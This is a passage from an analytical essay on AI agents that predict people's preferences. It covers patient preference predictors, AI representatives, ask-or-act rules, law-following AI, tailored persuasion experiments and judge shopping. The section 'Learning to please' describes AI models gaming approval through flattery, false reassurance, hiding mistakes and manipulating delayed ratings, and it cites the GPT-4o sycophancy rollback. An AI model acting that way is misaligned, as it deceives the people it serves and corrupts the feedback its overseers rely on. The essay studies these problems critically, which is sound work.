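The choice of test users greatly affects what a result shows. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) relies on three benchmarks with constructed or simulated users. One of them creates its users by mixing existing reward models in different proportions. Success with such users shows that a method can recover tastes that researchers built into them.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses real people but selects those most likely to show differences in taste. Its benchmark excludes anyone with fewer than five comparisons, prompts that leave little room for taste, and comparisons on which five AI judges largely agreed. Only 131 of the 13,383 users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, remained. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but a gain on them would be weak evidence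 of how much an ordinary user would benefit.

Personal material added about 12 percentage points in Park and colleagues' interview study, but hundreds of choices added nothing in Eldagla and colleagues' study, probably because the choices contained less information about the person. In a two-hour interview, people reveal their views on money, family and politics. A choice between two chatbot replies may show only that one was clearer, and almost everyone prefers a clear reply. If this explanation is right, an agent will learn more about the person it acts for from a few direct questions than from a long record of clicks.

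### Patients who cannot answer

An agent can't directly ask a patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia what they want. Relatives usually make the decision. To measure how well they do it, researchers ask people who can still speak for themselves which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, then ask their relatives to predict the answers. A 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives were right 68 percent of the time. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that many relatives find making these decisions very stressful. Often no option is medically best, which makes the patient's own values especially important.

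In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and preferred treatments. A model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to predict what that patient would want. Rid and Wendler argued that existing evidence suggested the model would predict an average person's preferences at least as accurately as relatives do.

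Matching relatives' average accuracy might not be enough, though. Suppose 68 percent of patients would refuse a certain treatment. A model that always predicted refusal would be right 68 percent of the time, as relatives are, but wrong about every patient who wanted the treatment. Relatives who were 68 percent accurate about each group would make as many mistakes, but the mistakes would be spread across both groups.

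*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes a related objection, that such a tool threatens the patient's autonomy. On this view, treatment decisions should rest on the patient's own values, and correlations with race, age or income are a poor substitute. The objection is strongest for people who differ from their group, such as a patient whose records list a religion they privately gave up years ago. It is weaker when the patient has no close relatives and the alternative is a doctor's guess.

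*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing a personalised version, known as a P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's writing, including social media posts, so that its predictions reflected the patient's own values. This answers the complaint about demographics, but the paper argues for the tool and does not report a trial of it.

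The evidence from digital twins is not very encouraging. Facebook posts did not consistently improve predictions of personality in Di Cursi and colleagues' study. Twins also accepted a slightly risky vaccine far more often than people usually do. A model with that bias would consent to treatments that many patients would refuse.

The title *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* suggests a further problem. A family doesn't need a model to read a patient's written statement that they never wanted to be on a ventilator, and a model has little to work with if the patient wrote nothing relevant. But many cases fall in between. In Park and colleagues' interviews, participants stated few of their survey answers outright but gave some basis for inferring many more.

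Accuracy alone doesn't determine who should decide. A patient may have wanted their daughter to make the decision even if a model would predict the patient's choices better, and respecting that wish is part of respecting the patient. The model's prediction could still help the daughter by serving as a second opinion and relieving her of some of the responsibility.

### Representatives in group decisions

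An agent may also have to speak for someone in a discussion. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2,290 people in Britain who had debated political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted a statement that the group might agree on. Everyone then critiqued the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other models to read a participant's opinion and write the critique in that person's place.

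They argued that a good representative should lead the group to an outcome the person would value as much as the one they would have reached by taking part, but doesn't need to reproduce the person's words. To measure this, they compared the final statement based on real critiques with the one based on simulated critiques, using another model to estimate how strongly the participant would agree with each. Critiques from models without special training lowered the estimated agreement significantly. Critiques from the trained models lowered it little or not at all, even when they replaced the real critiques of everyone in the group.

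This is only weak evidence that the models represented individuals. The mediating model's output tended not to reflect critiques that were far from the rest, so simulating one dissenter badly would hardly change the outcome, even though dissenters have the most to lose from poor representation. No participant rated the statements produced from the simulated critiques. The test participants were also not in the training data, so the models mainly learned from training how participants in general criticise a draft. Most of a model's information about an individual came from the opinion that person had written minutes earlier.

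In one example, a participant accepted some form of wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model wrote only that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances well, which removed the warning from the debate. The larger model kept the warning. Jarrett and colleagues recommend using such representatives in simulations, such as testing a decision procedure before using it with real people, but not as substitutes for people who are accountable for a decision.

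### When to ask and when to act

Small error rates add up when an agent makes many decisions. If it matches its principal's choice 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that 20 decisions all match is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of matching all 20, it would need to be right about 99.5 percent of the time on each. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that wrongly thinks its principal cares more about price than comfort will make the same mistake on every flight and hotel, so it will have more perfect runs than the formula implies and also more very bad ones.

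Requiring an agent to match every one of a person's decisions is too strict. Participants in the interview study repeated 79.5 percent of their own survey answers two weeks later. At that rate, a person would match all 20 of their earlier answers only about 1 percent of the time. Most of these changes would do no harm, and neither would most of an agent's errors on similar questions. The agent needs to find the few decisions on which an error would do serious harm.

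If p is the agent's probability of being right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of asking, it should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose an agent is 85 percent sure what its principal would choose, and a mistake would cost $200. The expected loss from acting without asking is 0.15 × $200 = $30, so the agent should ask if doing so takes $10 worth of the principal's time and attention. It should act without asking only if it were more than 95 percent sure, with the same possible loss, or if the possible loss were below about $67, with the same confidence. This assumes that the principal's answer removes the risk entirely. If asking only halved the chance of a mistake, it would still reduce the expected loss by $15, which is more than the $10 cost.

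The rule depends on how well calibrated the agent's confidence is. An agent that is 96 percent confident but right only 85 percent of the time will estimate its expected loss at $8 and go ahead, when the real figure is $30. The burden of asking also changes, because a tenth question in one afternoon annoys people more than the first. A principal who stops reading the questions and approves everything is no longer a safeguard. An agent can reduce both the annoyance and the automatic approvals by grouping small questions together and interrupting only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

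### Predicting how a court would rule

A perfectly loyal agent would help its principal commit fraud if the principal wanted to, so some limits on an agent have to come from outside the relationship. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people already use computers to commit crimes, and that agents as capable as human experts will increasingly be able to do the same. It proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* restates the idea in terms of principals and agents.

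An agent can obey the law only if it can tell whether an action is legal. It could do this by predicting how a court would rule on the action, which would use Holmes's definition of law as a prophecy of what courts will do as a design rule. The agent could then handle situations that no list of prohibited acts covers, and it could learn to predict rulings from the enormous record that courts have left.

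Predictions of Supreme Court rulings are a poor guide to how well an agent could predict whether its actions are legal, because the Court mostly chooses disputes that have divided other judges. Most legal questions an agent would face are far easier, such as whether it may forge a signature. For difficult questions, the agent needs a stricter threshold than a court probably ruling in its favour, which would allow actions with a 49 percent chance of being illegal. It could instead reason as it would about any uncertain decision, and refer doubtful and serious cases to a lawyer.

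The agent should predict how a court that knew all the facts would rule, rather than the chance of punishment, which it could lower by concealing evidence, as Holmes's bad man might. Hart's objection applies here too, because a forecaster may treat a likely conviction as one more drawback to weigh instead of a reason not to act. Designers could partly address this by barring the agent from any act it predicts the court would rule illegal, however much the act would benefit the principal.

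### Learning to please

The main objection to building agents around predicted approval is that they may learn to please people instead of helping them. Good work raises a person's rating of an agent, but so do flattery, false reassurance and hiding mistakes. An agent that searches many possible actions for the highest predicted rating will tend to choose one that looks better than it is.

Training a model on people's approval can make it too agreeable. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this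 had weakened the training that kept sycophancy in check. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the simulated justices rarely objected when an advocate gave up their own case, which suggests that a model can stay too agreeable even when instructed to be tough.

One remedy is to collect ratings later. Suppose an investor asks whether a business plan is sound, and the business fails within a year. Praise might earn 9 out of 10 at first but 3 a year later. An honest warning might earn 6 at first and 9 a year later, so training on the later ratings would reward the warning over the praise. Liang and colleagues tested a version of this in *RLHS* (2025) by showing evaluators the simulated consequences of advice before they rated it. In simulated shopping tasks, assistants trained this way served users better than those trained on immediate ratings. But an agent could still manipulate later ratings by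 persuading the investor that the failure was bad luck, and a detailed model of the investor would make that easier.

Developers can also restrict what a model of a person may influence. An assistant has good reason to write short, informal answers for someone who likes them, but it should not confirm a false claim just because that person believes it. OpenAI takes roughly this approach in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style adapts to the user under the new version. OpenAI's models can argue for a particular view if a user asks, but they should not treat a guess about what the user wants to hear as such a request.

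According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within firm limits and under human oversight, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value. An instruction is therefore strong evidence of a person's aims, but earlier conversations and stored memories also count. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises the change to the Spec as requiring the model to understand what people want instead of following their words literally.

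OpenAI does not give the model much freedom to act on its own conclusions about what a user really wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects literal obedience, optimising for "immediate approval", and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can raise the possibility that they will regret it, but it should not treat its forecast of their eventual view as "a decision the user has already made." In terms of the four targets, the model uses its prediction of the user's considered choice to decide what to say, and leaves the choice to the user. OpenAI is also wary of letting models act on their own view of what is good. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously.

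This is a reasonable compromise when the user is available to answer, but it is less help to an agent working overnight, which has to choose between waiting and acting on a forecast. OpenAI's models also don't yet follow the Spec completely. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) reported that the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range on an earlier version. Mowshowitz approves of much of the new guidance but complains that many of its examples have obvious answers, which teaches a model little about cases where a person's present wishes and considered wishes conflict.

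## Experiments on persuasion tailored to the individual

The information that helps an agent serve someone could also help other people influence them. An agent that knows its principal would pay extra for a quiet room can book one, but a hotel that knows this can sell that person an upgrade they don't need. AI-written messages often persuade people without using any information about them, though. To measure the added danger of personal data, researchers have to test whether an AI is more persuasive when it knows something about a person than when it uses the single message that works best for everyone.

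### Measuring the gain from tailoring

In the clearest design, researchers randomly assign people to three groups. One group reads messages tailored to each person, another reads an untailored message for the same position, and a control group reads no persuasive message. Everyone then gives their opinion. Comparison with the control group shows how far each kind of message moved people, and

gain from tailoring = average opinion after tailored messages − average opinion after the untailored message

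Tailoring can help only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose an argument about cost moves one voter by 8 points and another by 6, while an argument about fairness moves them by 5 and 4. The second voter is harder to persuade, but cost is the better argument for both, so tailoring gains nothing. If the fairness argument instead moved the second voter by 10 points, sending each voter the better argument would move them by an average of 9 points, compared with 7.5 if both received the fairness argument. A persuader therefore needs to know which argument would change a person's decision, which is different from knowing what that person will decide.

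*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used this design with 8,587 Americans. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words for one of four political positions. For the tailored group, GPT-4 received between one and nine of each person's facts. A fourth group read messages tailored to incorrect facts. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, relative to the control group.

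| Issue | Tailored | Untailored | Tailored to incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages moved people 1.4 points less than the untailored ones. The reported P-value of 0.23 implies a margin of error of roughly 2.2 points, so tailoring could still have a small benefit. Giving GPT-4 more facts made no clear difference. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

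Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments may appeal to almost everyone. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what people in a particular group believe, or may have treated them all as alike, which is also a weakness of digital twins.

### The choice of comparison message

In the NATO results, correctly tailored messages did almost five points better than incorrectly tailored ones but almost three points worse than untailored ones. Without the untailored group for comparison, tailoring would have appeared to be a large success.

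*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. ChatGPT or an earlier model wrote ads and political appeals for people with different personalities or moral views. In most of the experiments, the researchers tested whether people preferred the messages that matched their own traits. Extraverts, for example, tended to prefer an iPhone ad written for extraverts to one written for introverts. The first ad may have been better than an ordinary ad, or the second may only have been worse, and much of the paper's evidence has this limitation. Across all the experiments, 20 of 33 tests found a statistically significant benefit from matching.

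The last experiment did include ordinary ads. ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to each of 297 people's most distinctive personality trait. When the researchers counted only the first ad each person saw for a product, people rated the tailored Rome ads 0.43 points higher than the ordinary ones on a seven-point scale and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. When the researchers compared each person's responses to both Rome ads, the difference in what people would pay fell to $58. Tailoring had no clear benefit for the sneakers.

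This is evidence that tailoring can improve an ad, but the ordinary ads were not especially strong. The researchers asked ChatGPT only to "write a short ad" for each product, while Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to make its untailored messages as persuasive as possible. The tailored Rome ads printed in the paper are also longer than the ordinary one, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra detail.

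### Tailoring in conversation

Tailoring might work better in a conversation than in a written message, because the persuader can respond to objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated political and social questions for about ten minutes with either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

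The researchers compared the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds by 81 percent relative to human opponents without personal information. GPT-4 without the facts raised them by 22 percent, which could easily be chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the facts.

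The 81 percent figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating an AI. The effect of tailoring alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in the calculation. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from a 3 percent decrease to a 128 percent increase.

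Suppose that 500 of every thousand people who debated the untailored GPT-4 ended up agreeing with it. With tailoring, a 49 percent increase in the odds would raise that number by about 98, to 598. The interval runs from 7 fewer people to 195 more, so the result is consistent with either a large benefit or none.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gives a more precise estimate. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, either alone or with nine demographic and political facts about them. The researchers put this information in the prompt, used it to train the model, or used it to choose the most promising of several replies.

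Tailoring added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Other changes to the AI made a much larger difference.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| Using a trained model to pick the most persuasive replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
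| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring | 0.4 |

The comparisons involve different models, so small differences between rows mean little, but tailoring clearly comes last. The number of facts in a conversation mattered much more than tailoring. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so tailoring was worth about one or two extra claims. The claims did not have to be true, and when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to emphasise information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

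The value of knowing the person is probably greater than 0.43 points, because every model could also use what the person said in the conversation. Someone who says they oppose a tax because it would hurt farmers has told the model which objection to answer. The experiment measured only the additional effect of information supplied in advance.

Both smaller political experiments are consistent with a gain of about half a point. That gain falls within Hackenburg and Margetts's margin of error, and Salvi and colleagues could not rule out an effect close to zero. Even a gain this small may be worthwhile if tailoring costs almost nothing. Jacob Teeny, who worked with Matz on the personality experiments, argues in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* that AI has allowed "the industrialization of influence" by making individual messages cheap.

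More recent work also suggests that AI is persuasive because of the amount of information it provides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in thousands of text conversations. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, open questions or the other person's values were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

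### Richer data and repeated contact

Most of these experiments gave the AI only basic facts about each person. In Park and colleagues' study, such facts helped far less than interviews did in predicting people's answers. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to a trait shouldn't help if the trait doesn't matter to the person. A message tailored to Catholics, for example, may be no more persuasive to someone who rarely thinks about being Catholic. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result didn't rule out a benefit from tailoring, because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

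The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own explanations of their opinions, which should be more useful information, but the gain stayed below one point. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, in which personalised conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent for two months. However, that is the effect of the whole conversation, and most of it might have come from the evidence the AI presented.

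*Ψ-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models persuade simulated clients. Models that could see a client's full profile scored significantly higher. This is weak evidence about people, because another model judged the conversations and a simulated client may follow its profile more closely than a person would.

An assistant that remembers its user could collect far more information than a survey. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a language model about their relationships once a day for five days. One version of the model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. None of the versions tried to lead people to a particular conclusion, so the experiment measured trust and reliance rather than persuasion.

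People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the model. After the first conversation, people who used either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice than people who used the ordinary one, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, so personal data can't explain its lower score. The instructions to personalise replies may have put people off. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

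The number of personal details people revealed rose fastest with the version that had memory. In a separate task at the end, people who had used that version also accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. These results were exploratory, and some may be due to chance. If they hold up, a persuader with months of contact could have an advantage that would not show up in any single conversation, but five days of advice is too little to test that.

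### Attitudes and actions

Nearly all of these studies measured opinions, ratings or stated intentions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, instead asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and donate money. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. That is the effect of AI persuasion as a whole, not of tailoring.

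The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across eight persuasion strategies, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies. Emphasising facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Tailoring could therefore do little to change opinions and still affect what people do, or the reverse. Matz and colleagues' results give some reason to expect less effect on behaviour. In one of their experiments, people rated matched ads and speeches as more effective, but were not clearly willing to pay or donate more.

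Phishing experiments measure behaviour more directly. Heiding and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) that 54 percent of recipients clicked a link in AI-tailored emails, compared with 12 percent for generic ones, although the emails also differed in ways other than tailoring.

### Whether officials would respond in the same way

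None of these experiments tested judges or senior officials. Most participants were members of the public paid to take online surveys. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research on AI persuasion also relied mainly on American and British participants and questions of public policy.

Officials may be more exposed to tailored persuasion because they leave long public records. Judges explain in their opinions which arguments they accepted and why, and this is much more useful to a persuader than their age or party. Zheng and colleagues found that their profiles of justices helped models predict votes, but they did not test whether such profiles would help a lawyer write an argument that changed a vote.

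In the petition experiments, the AI's effect on action was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A legislator who already likes a proposal may likewise need only some encouragement to sponsor it, so a persuader may not need to change an official's mind. Speeches and past votes make sympathetic legislators easy to find.

Officials' knowledge of their subject protects them somewhat, but perhaps not much. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Expecting to be a target may not help much either. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political ads tailored to personality. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention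 helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a simple warning offered some protection against persuasive chatbots.

Staff are probably a better safeguard. Participants in the comparison with human persuaders were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. A judge's law clerks, however, can look up every case a brief cites. An aide who cuts a long submission to two pages also removes much of the volume that seems to make AI persuasive. But staff can be persuaded too, and a clerk's views may be easier to influence because fewer people are watching.

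Courts also hear from both sides. A lawyer who tailors a brief to one justice can expect opposing counsel to attack its weakest points, whereas the participants who talked to a persuasive chatbot had no opposing expert to point out what it had omitted. A minister who meets a lobbyist alone also lacks this protection.

Judges also usually have to give reasons for their decisions, which makes it harder for them to act on flattery or an emotional appeal. This requirement protects less against a sound argument chosen to suit a particular judge, because the argument gives the judge reasons that can be published.

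Delaying a decision could weaken the influence of persuasion, since the effect of the AI conversations on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But Supreme Court justices usually take their first vote within days of oral argument, and a lobbyist can try to persuade a legislator again before the vote.

These considerations suggest that a judge hearing a contested case is harder to influence than a typical survey participant, but an official who takes private meetings may not be. Researchers could test this by giving several hundred retired judges or local councillors invented cases with tailored, untailored or neutral briefs. Giving half of the participants an opposing brief as well would show how much protection a hearing provides. The average result would still be a poor guide to how a particular justice would respond.

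## How parties can exploit predictions of officials, and what limits them

Changing an official's mind is only one way to profit from a prediction. A plaintiff who can forecast how two judges would rule may not need to persuade either of them, because it may be enough to file the case where the friendlier one sits. A party can exploit a forecast in five ways:

- choosing the official who will decide
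- choosing the moment, such as when to file a case or call a vote
- choosing the argument that suits the official
- settling with an opponent on terms that reflect the expected decision
- trading on the outcome, for example by betting on a ruling

### The value of choosing a judge

Suppose a plaintiff has a claim for $1 million and the court has two judges. One grants 30 percent of such claims and the other grants 70 percent. If the court assigns the case at random, the plaintiff's expected award is

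0.5 × 0.30 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0.70 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Before the more generous judge it is $700,000. Choosing the judge is therefore worth $200,000 more than random assignment and $400,000 more than drawing the stricter judge.

The plaintiff needs only the two judges' grant rates for this, not a model of how either judge reasons. But the difference between the rates has to come from the judges, not their caseloads. If the judge who grants 70 percent of claims does so only because those claims are stronger, moving a weak claim to that judge won't improve its chances. The plaintiff therefore needs to compare judges who receive similar cases, as in the comparison of asylum judges in Miami.

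### Patent cases in Waco

Lawyers call this practice judge shopping, and the best-documented recent example involved no AI. Alan Albright was the only federal district judge in Waco, Texas, and the local rules let patent owners file there directly. Albright handled 23 percent of all patent cases filed in the United States in 2021, according to the law firm Goodwin's article *Chief Judge of Western District of Texas Changes Waco Patent Case Assignment System* (2022).

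Plaintiffs were predicting how Albright would handle a case as well as how he would rule. He had been a patent lawyer and openly said he wanted patent cases. Soon after his appointment, he set early deadlines for each side to lay out its position and for the hearing at which a judge decides what the patent's terms mean. A plaintiff could expect a fast case before a judge who wanted to hear it, which puts pressure on a defendant however the judge finally rules.

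In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new Waco patent cases go at random to a group of about a dozen judges, including Albright. Goodwin's *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments* (2023) compares the same month before and after the order. In August 2021, plaintiffs filed 78 patent cases in Waco and Albright received 76. In August 2022 they filed 53 and he received 21, or 40 percent. An even draw among twelve judges would have given him about 8 percent.

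Judge Albright kept so many patent cases because the district sent each new complaint to the judge who already had related cases about the same patents. Two years later he still received 48 percent of Waco's patent filings, according to RPX's *Judge Albright Still Sees Most of Waco’s Patent Cases* (2024). However, companies that own patents but make no products sued 54 new defendants there in the second quarter of 2024, down from 103 a year earlier.

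Patent filings in the whole district fell less at first, from an average of 82 a month in the first half of 2022 to 64 after the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize*. Some plaintiffs may have stayed because a 40 percent chance of getting Albright was still attractive, and others because they liked the district for different reasons.

By 2026 patent plaintiffs were filing in large numbers in another Texas division, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026), which also reports that Albright was stepping down. Law360's *Will WDTX Remain A Patent Fixture Without Albright?* found lawyers divided over whether the district would keep attracting patent cases without him. The order made it harder for plaintiffs to choose one judge, but they could still choose among courts. *Forum Crowding*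 points out that a sudden rise in cases can also burden the civil rights plaintiffs and criminal defendants who share the court.

### Single-judge divisions in Texas

The same method works for challenges to government policy. Federal districts are split into divisions, some with only one judge. In 1988 Congress dropped the requirement that plaintiffs show a connection to a particular division, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, although some districts kept a similar rule. Justice Action Center's *What is the difference between district and circuit court?* counted 27 divisions in Texas. In seven of them the state could be certain which judge it would get when it sued the federal government, and in 18 there were only one or two possible judges.

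The law professor Stephen Vladeck analysed 28 lawsuits that Texas had brought against the Biden administration and found that the state had filed 20 of them in Texas (Casady, 2022, *UT Law Prof Calls Out Texas' 'Deliberate Strategy of Judge Shopping'*). An American Bar Association report on judge shopping (ABA, 2023) cites a separate count of 19 challenges from 2021 and 2022, 18 of which went to judges appointed by presidents of the opposite party from the administration. Of those 18, seven were in single-judge divisions and eight in divisions with two judges.

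The party figure alone is weak evidence of judge shopping, because Republican presidents appointed most of the federal judges in Texas. The choice of divisions is stronger evidence. Texas could have filed in Houston or Dallas, where many judges share the cases, but it mostly filed where it could predict which judge it would get.

The federal government now uses the same courts. In a September 2026 interview with KERA News, a public broadcaster in North Texas, the New York Times reporter Mattathias Schwartz said that the Trump administration objects to single judges controlling national policy when it loses, but brings cases to North Texas to get such rulings in its favour. KERA also says that nearly all cases there go to Reed O'Connor, the district's chief judge, who sits in Fort Worth. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Judge Pittman Wants Proof Lawsuits Belong in His Courtroom*, published about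 a year earlier, says that O'Connor's colleague Mark Pittman heard nearly half of the cases filed in Fort Worth. The two accounts may differ because assignments changed in between, or because KERA means only the government's own cases.

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, tried to make it harder for litigants to choose their judge. Its new policy, described in *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (U.S. Courts, 2024), says a district should pick at random from all its judges when a civil lawsuit seeks to block or compel action by a state or the federal government. The committee behind the policy reasoned that filing locally matters less when a ruling could affect a whole state or the country. Districts may still assign other civil cases, such as ordinary contract disputes, to a division's only judge.

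The policy is only a recommendation, as ABA Journal's *Venue is not a continental breakfast* notes, and the Northern District of Texas declined to follow it. WHDH's *Texas federal court district rebuffs effort to curb judge shopping tactic* quotes the chief judge's letter, which said that the consensus among his colleagues was to change nothing "at this time." The law professor Paul Gugliuzza called the policy "entirely toothless" in Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US courts anti-judge shopping guidelines*. The same article reports that Senator Mitch McConnell and other conservatives objected that random assignment would favour liberal groups, which could file in districts where Democratic presidents had appointed most of the judges and would not need to pick a particular judge. McConnell was right that parties can still choose the district when cases are assigned at random within it,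 but that is as much a reason to widen the pool of judges beyond the district as to abandon random assignment.

A Senate Republican has since introduced a bill to curb judge shopping, but court observers quoted in Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* doubt it would make much difference.

### Timing and lobbying

A party that can't choose its judge may still be able to decide when to file. If the stricter judge in the example takes all new cases this month and the more generous one takes them next month, waiting is worth $400,000 minus the cost of the delay. Similarly, campaigning lawyers may wait years for the membership of the Supreme Court to change before bringing a constitutional challenge. Legislative leaders also postpone votes they expect to lose.

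Lobbyists can use forecasts to choose which officials to approach and when. A lobbyist with time to meet ten senators before a vote has little reason to visit those whose votes are already certain. The flip scores that Helm, Chen and colleagues calculated for senators could help identify those whose votes are uncertain.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients were therefore paying for something tied to that senator, but most of it may have been access rather than knowledge of how the senator makes decisions. A model can predict what a senator will do but can't get anyone an appointment, so AI would replace only part of what these lobbyists sell.

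### Settling in the shadow of a forecast

Most civil disputes never reach a judge's decision, so a forecast often affects the price of a settlement instead. Let D be the amount at stake. The plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is p, the defendant thinks it is d, and going to trial would cost them C₁ and C₂. The plaintiff will accept anything above pD − C₁, and the defendant will pay anything up to dD + C₂. They have no room to settle when

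(p − d) × D > C₁ + C₂

If $1 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $100,000, the two sides go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's. If both sides know they have drawn a judge with whom the plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning, they can settle anywhere between $600,000 and $800,000. With a judge who makes that chance 30 percent, the range is $200,000 to $400,000.

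An informed party can exploit an uninformed one. Suppose the case has gone to the 70 percent judge and only the defendant knows the judge's record. The plaintiff assumes an even chance of winning and will accept as little as $400,000, which is $200,000 less than an informed plaintiff would take. If the case goes to the 30 percent judge instead, the plaintiff still wants at least $400,000, which is the most the defendant will pay. That leaves almost no room for a settlement, because only one side has the forecast.

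George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that plaintiffs should win roughly half of the cases that reach judgment, however generous the law is. When the law clearly favours one side, both parties can see it and settle. They mainly disagree enough to go to trial when a case is close to the legal dividing line, and such cases should fall about equally on either side. The prediction assumes that the parties forecast reasonably well and have similar amounts at stake. It may not hold in criminal cases, because a defendant facing prison may go to trial even with a very poor chance of winning.

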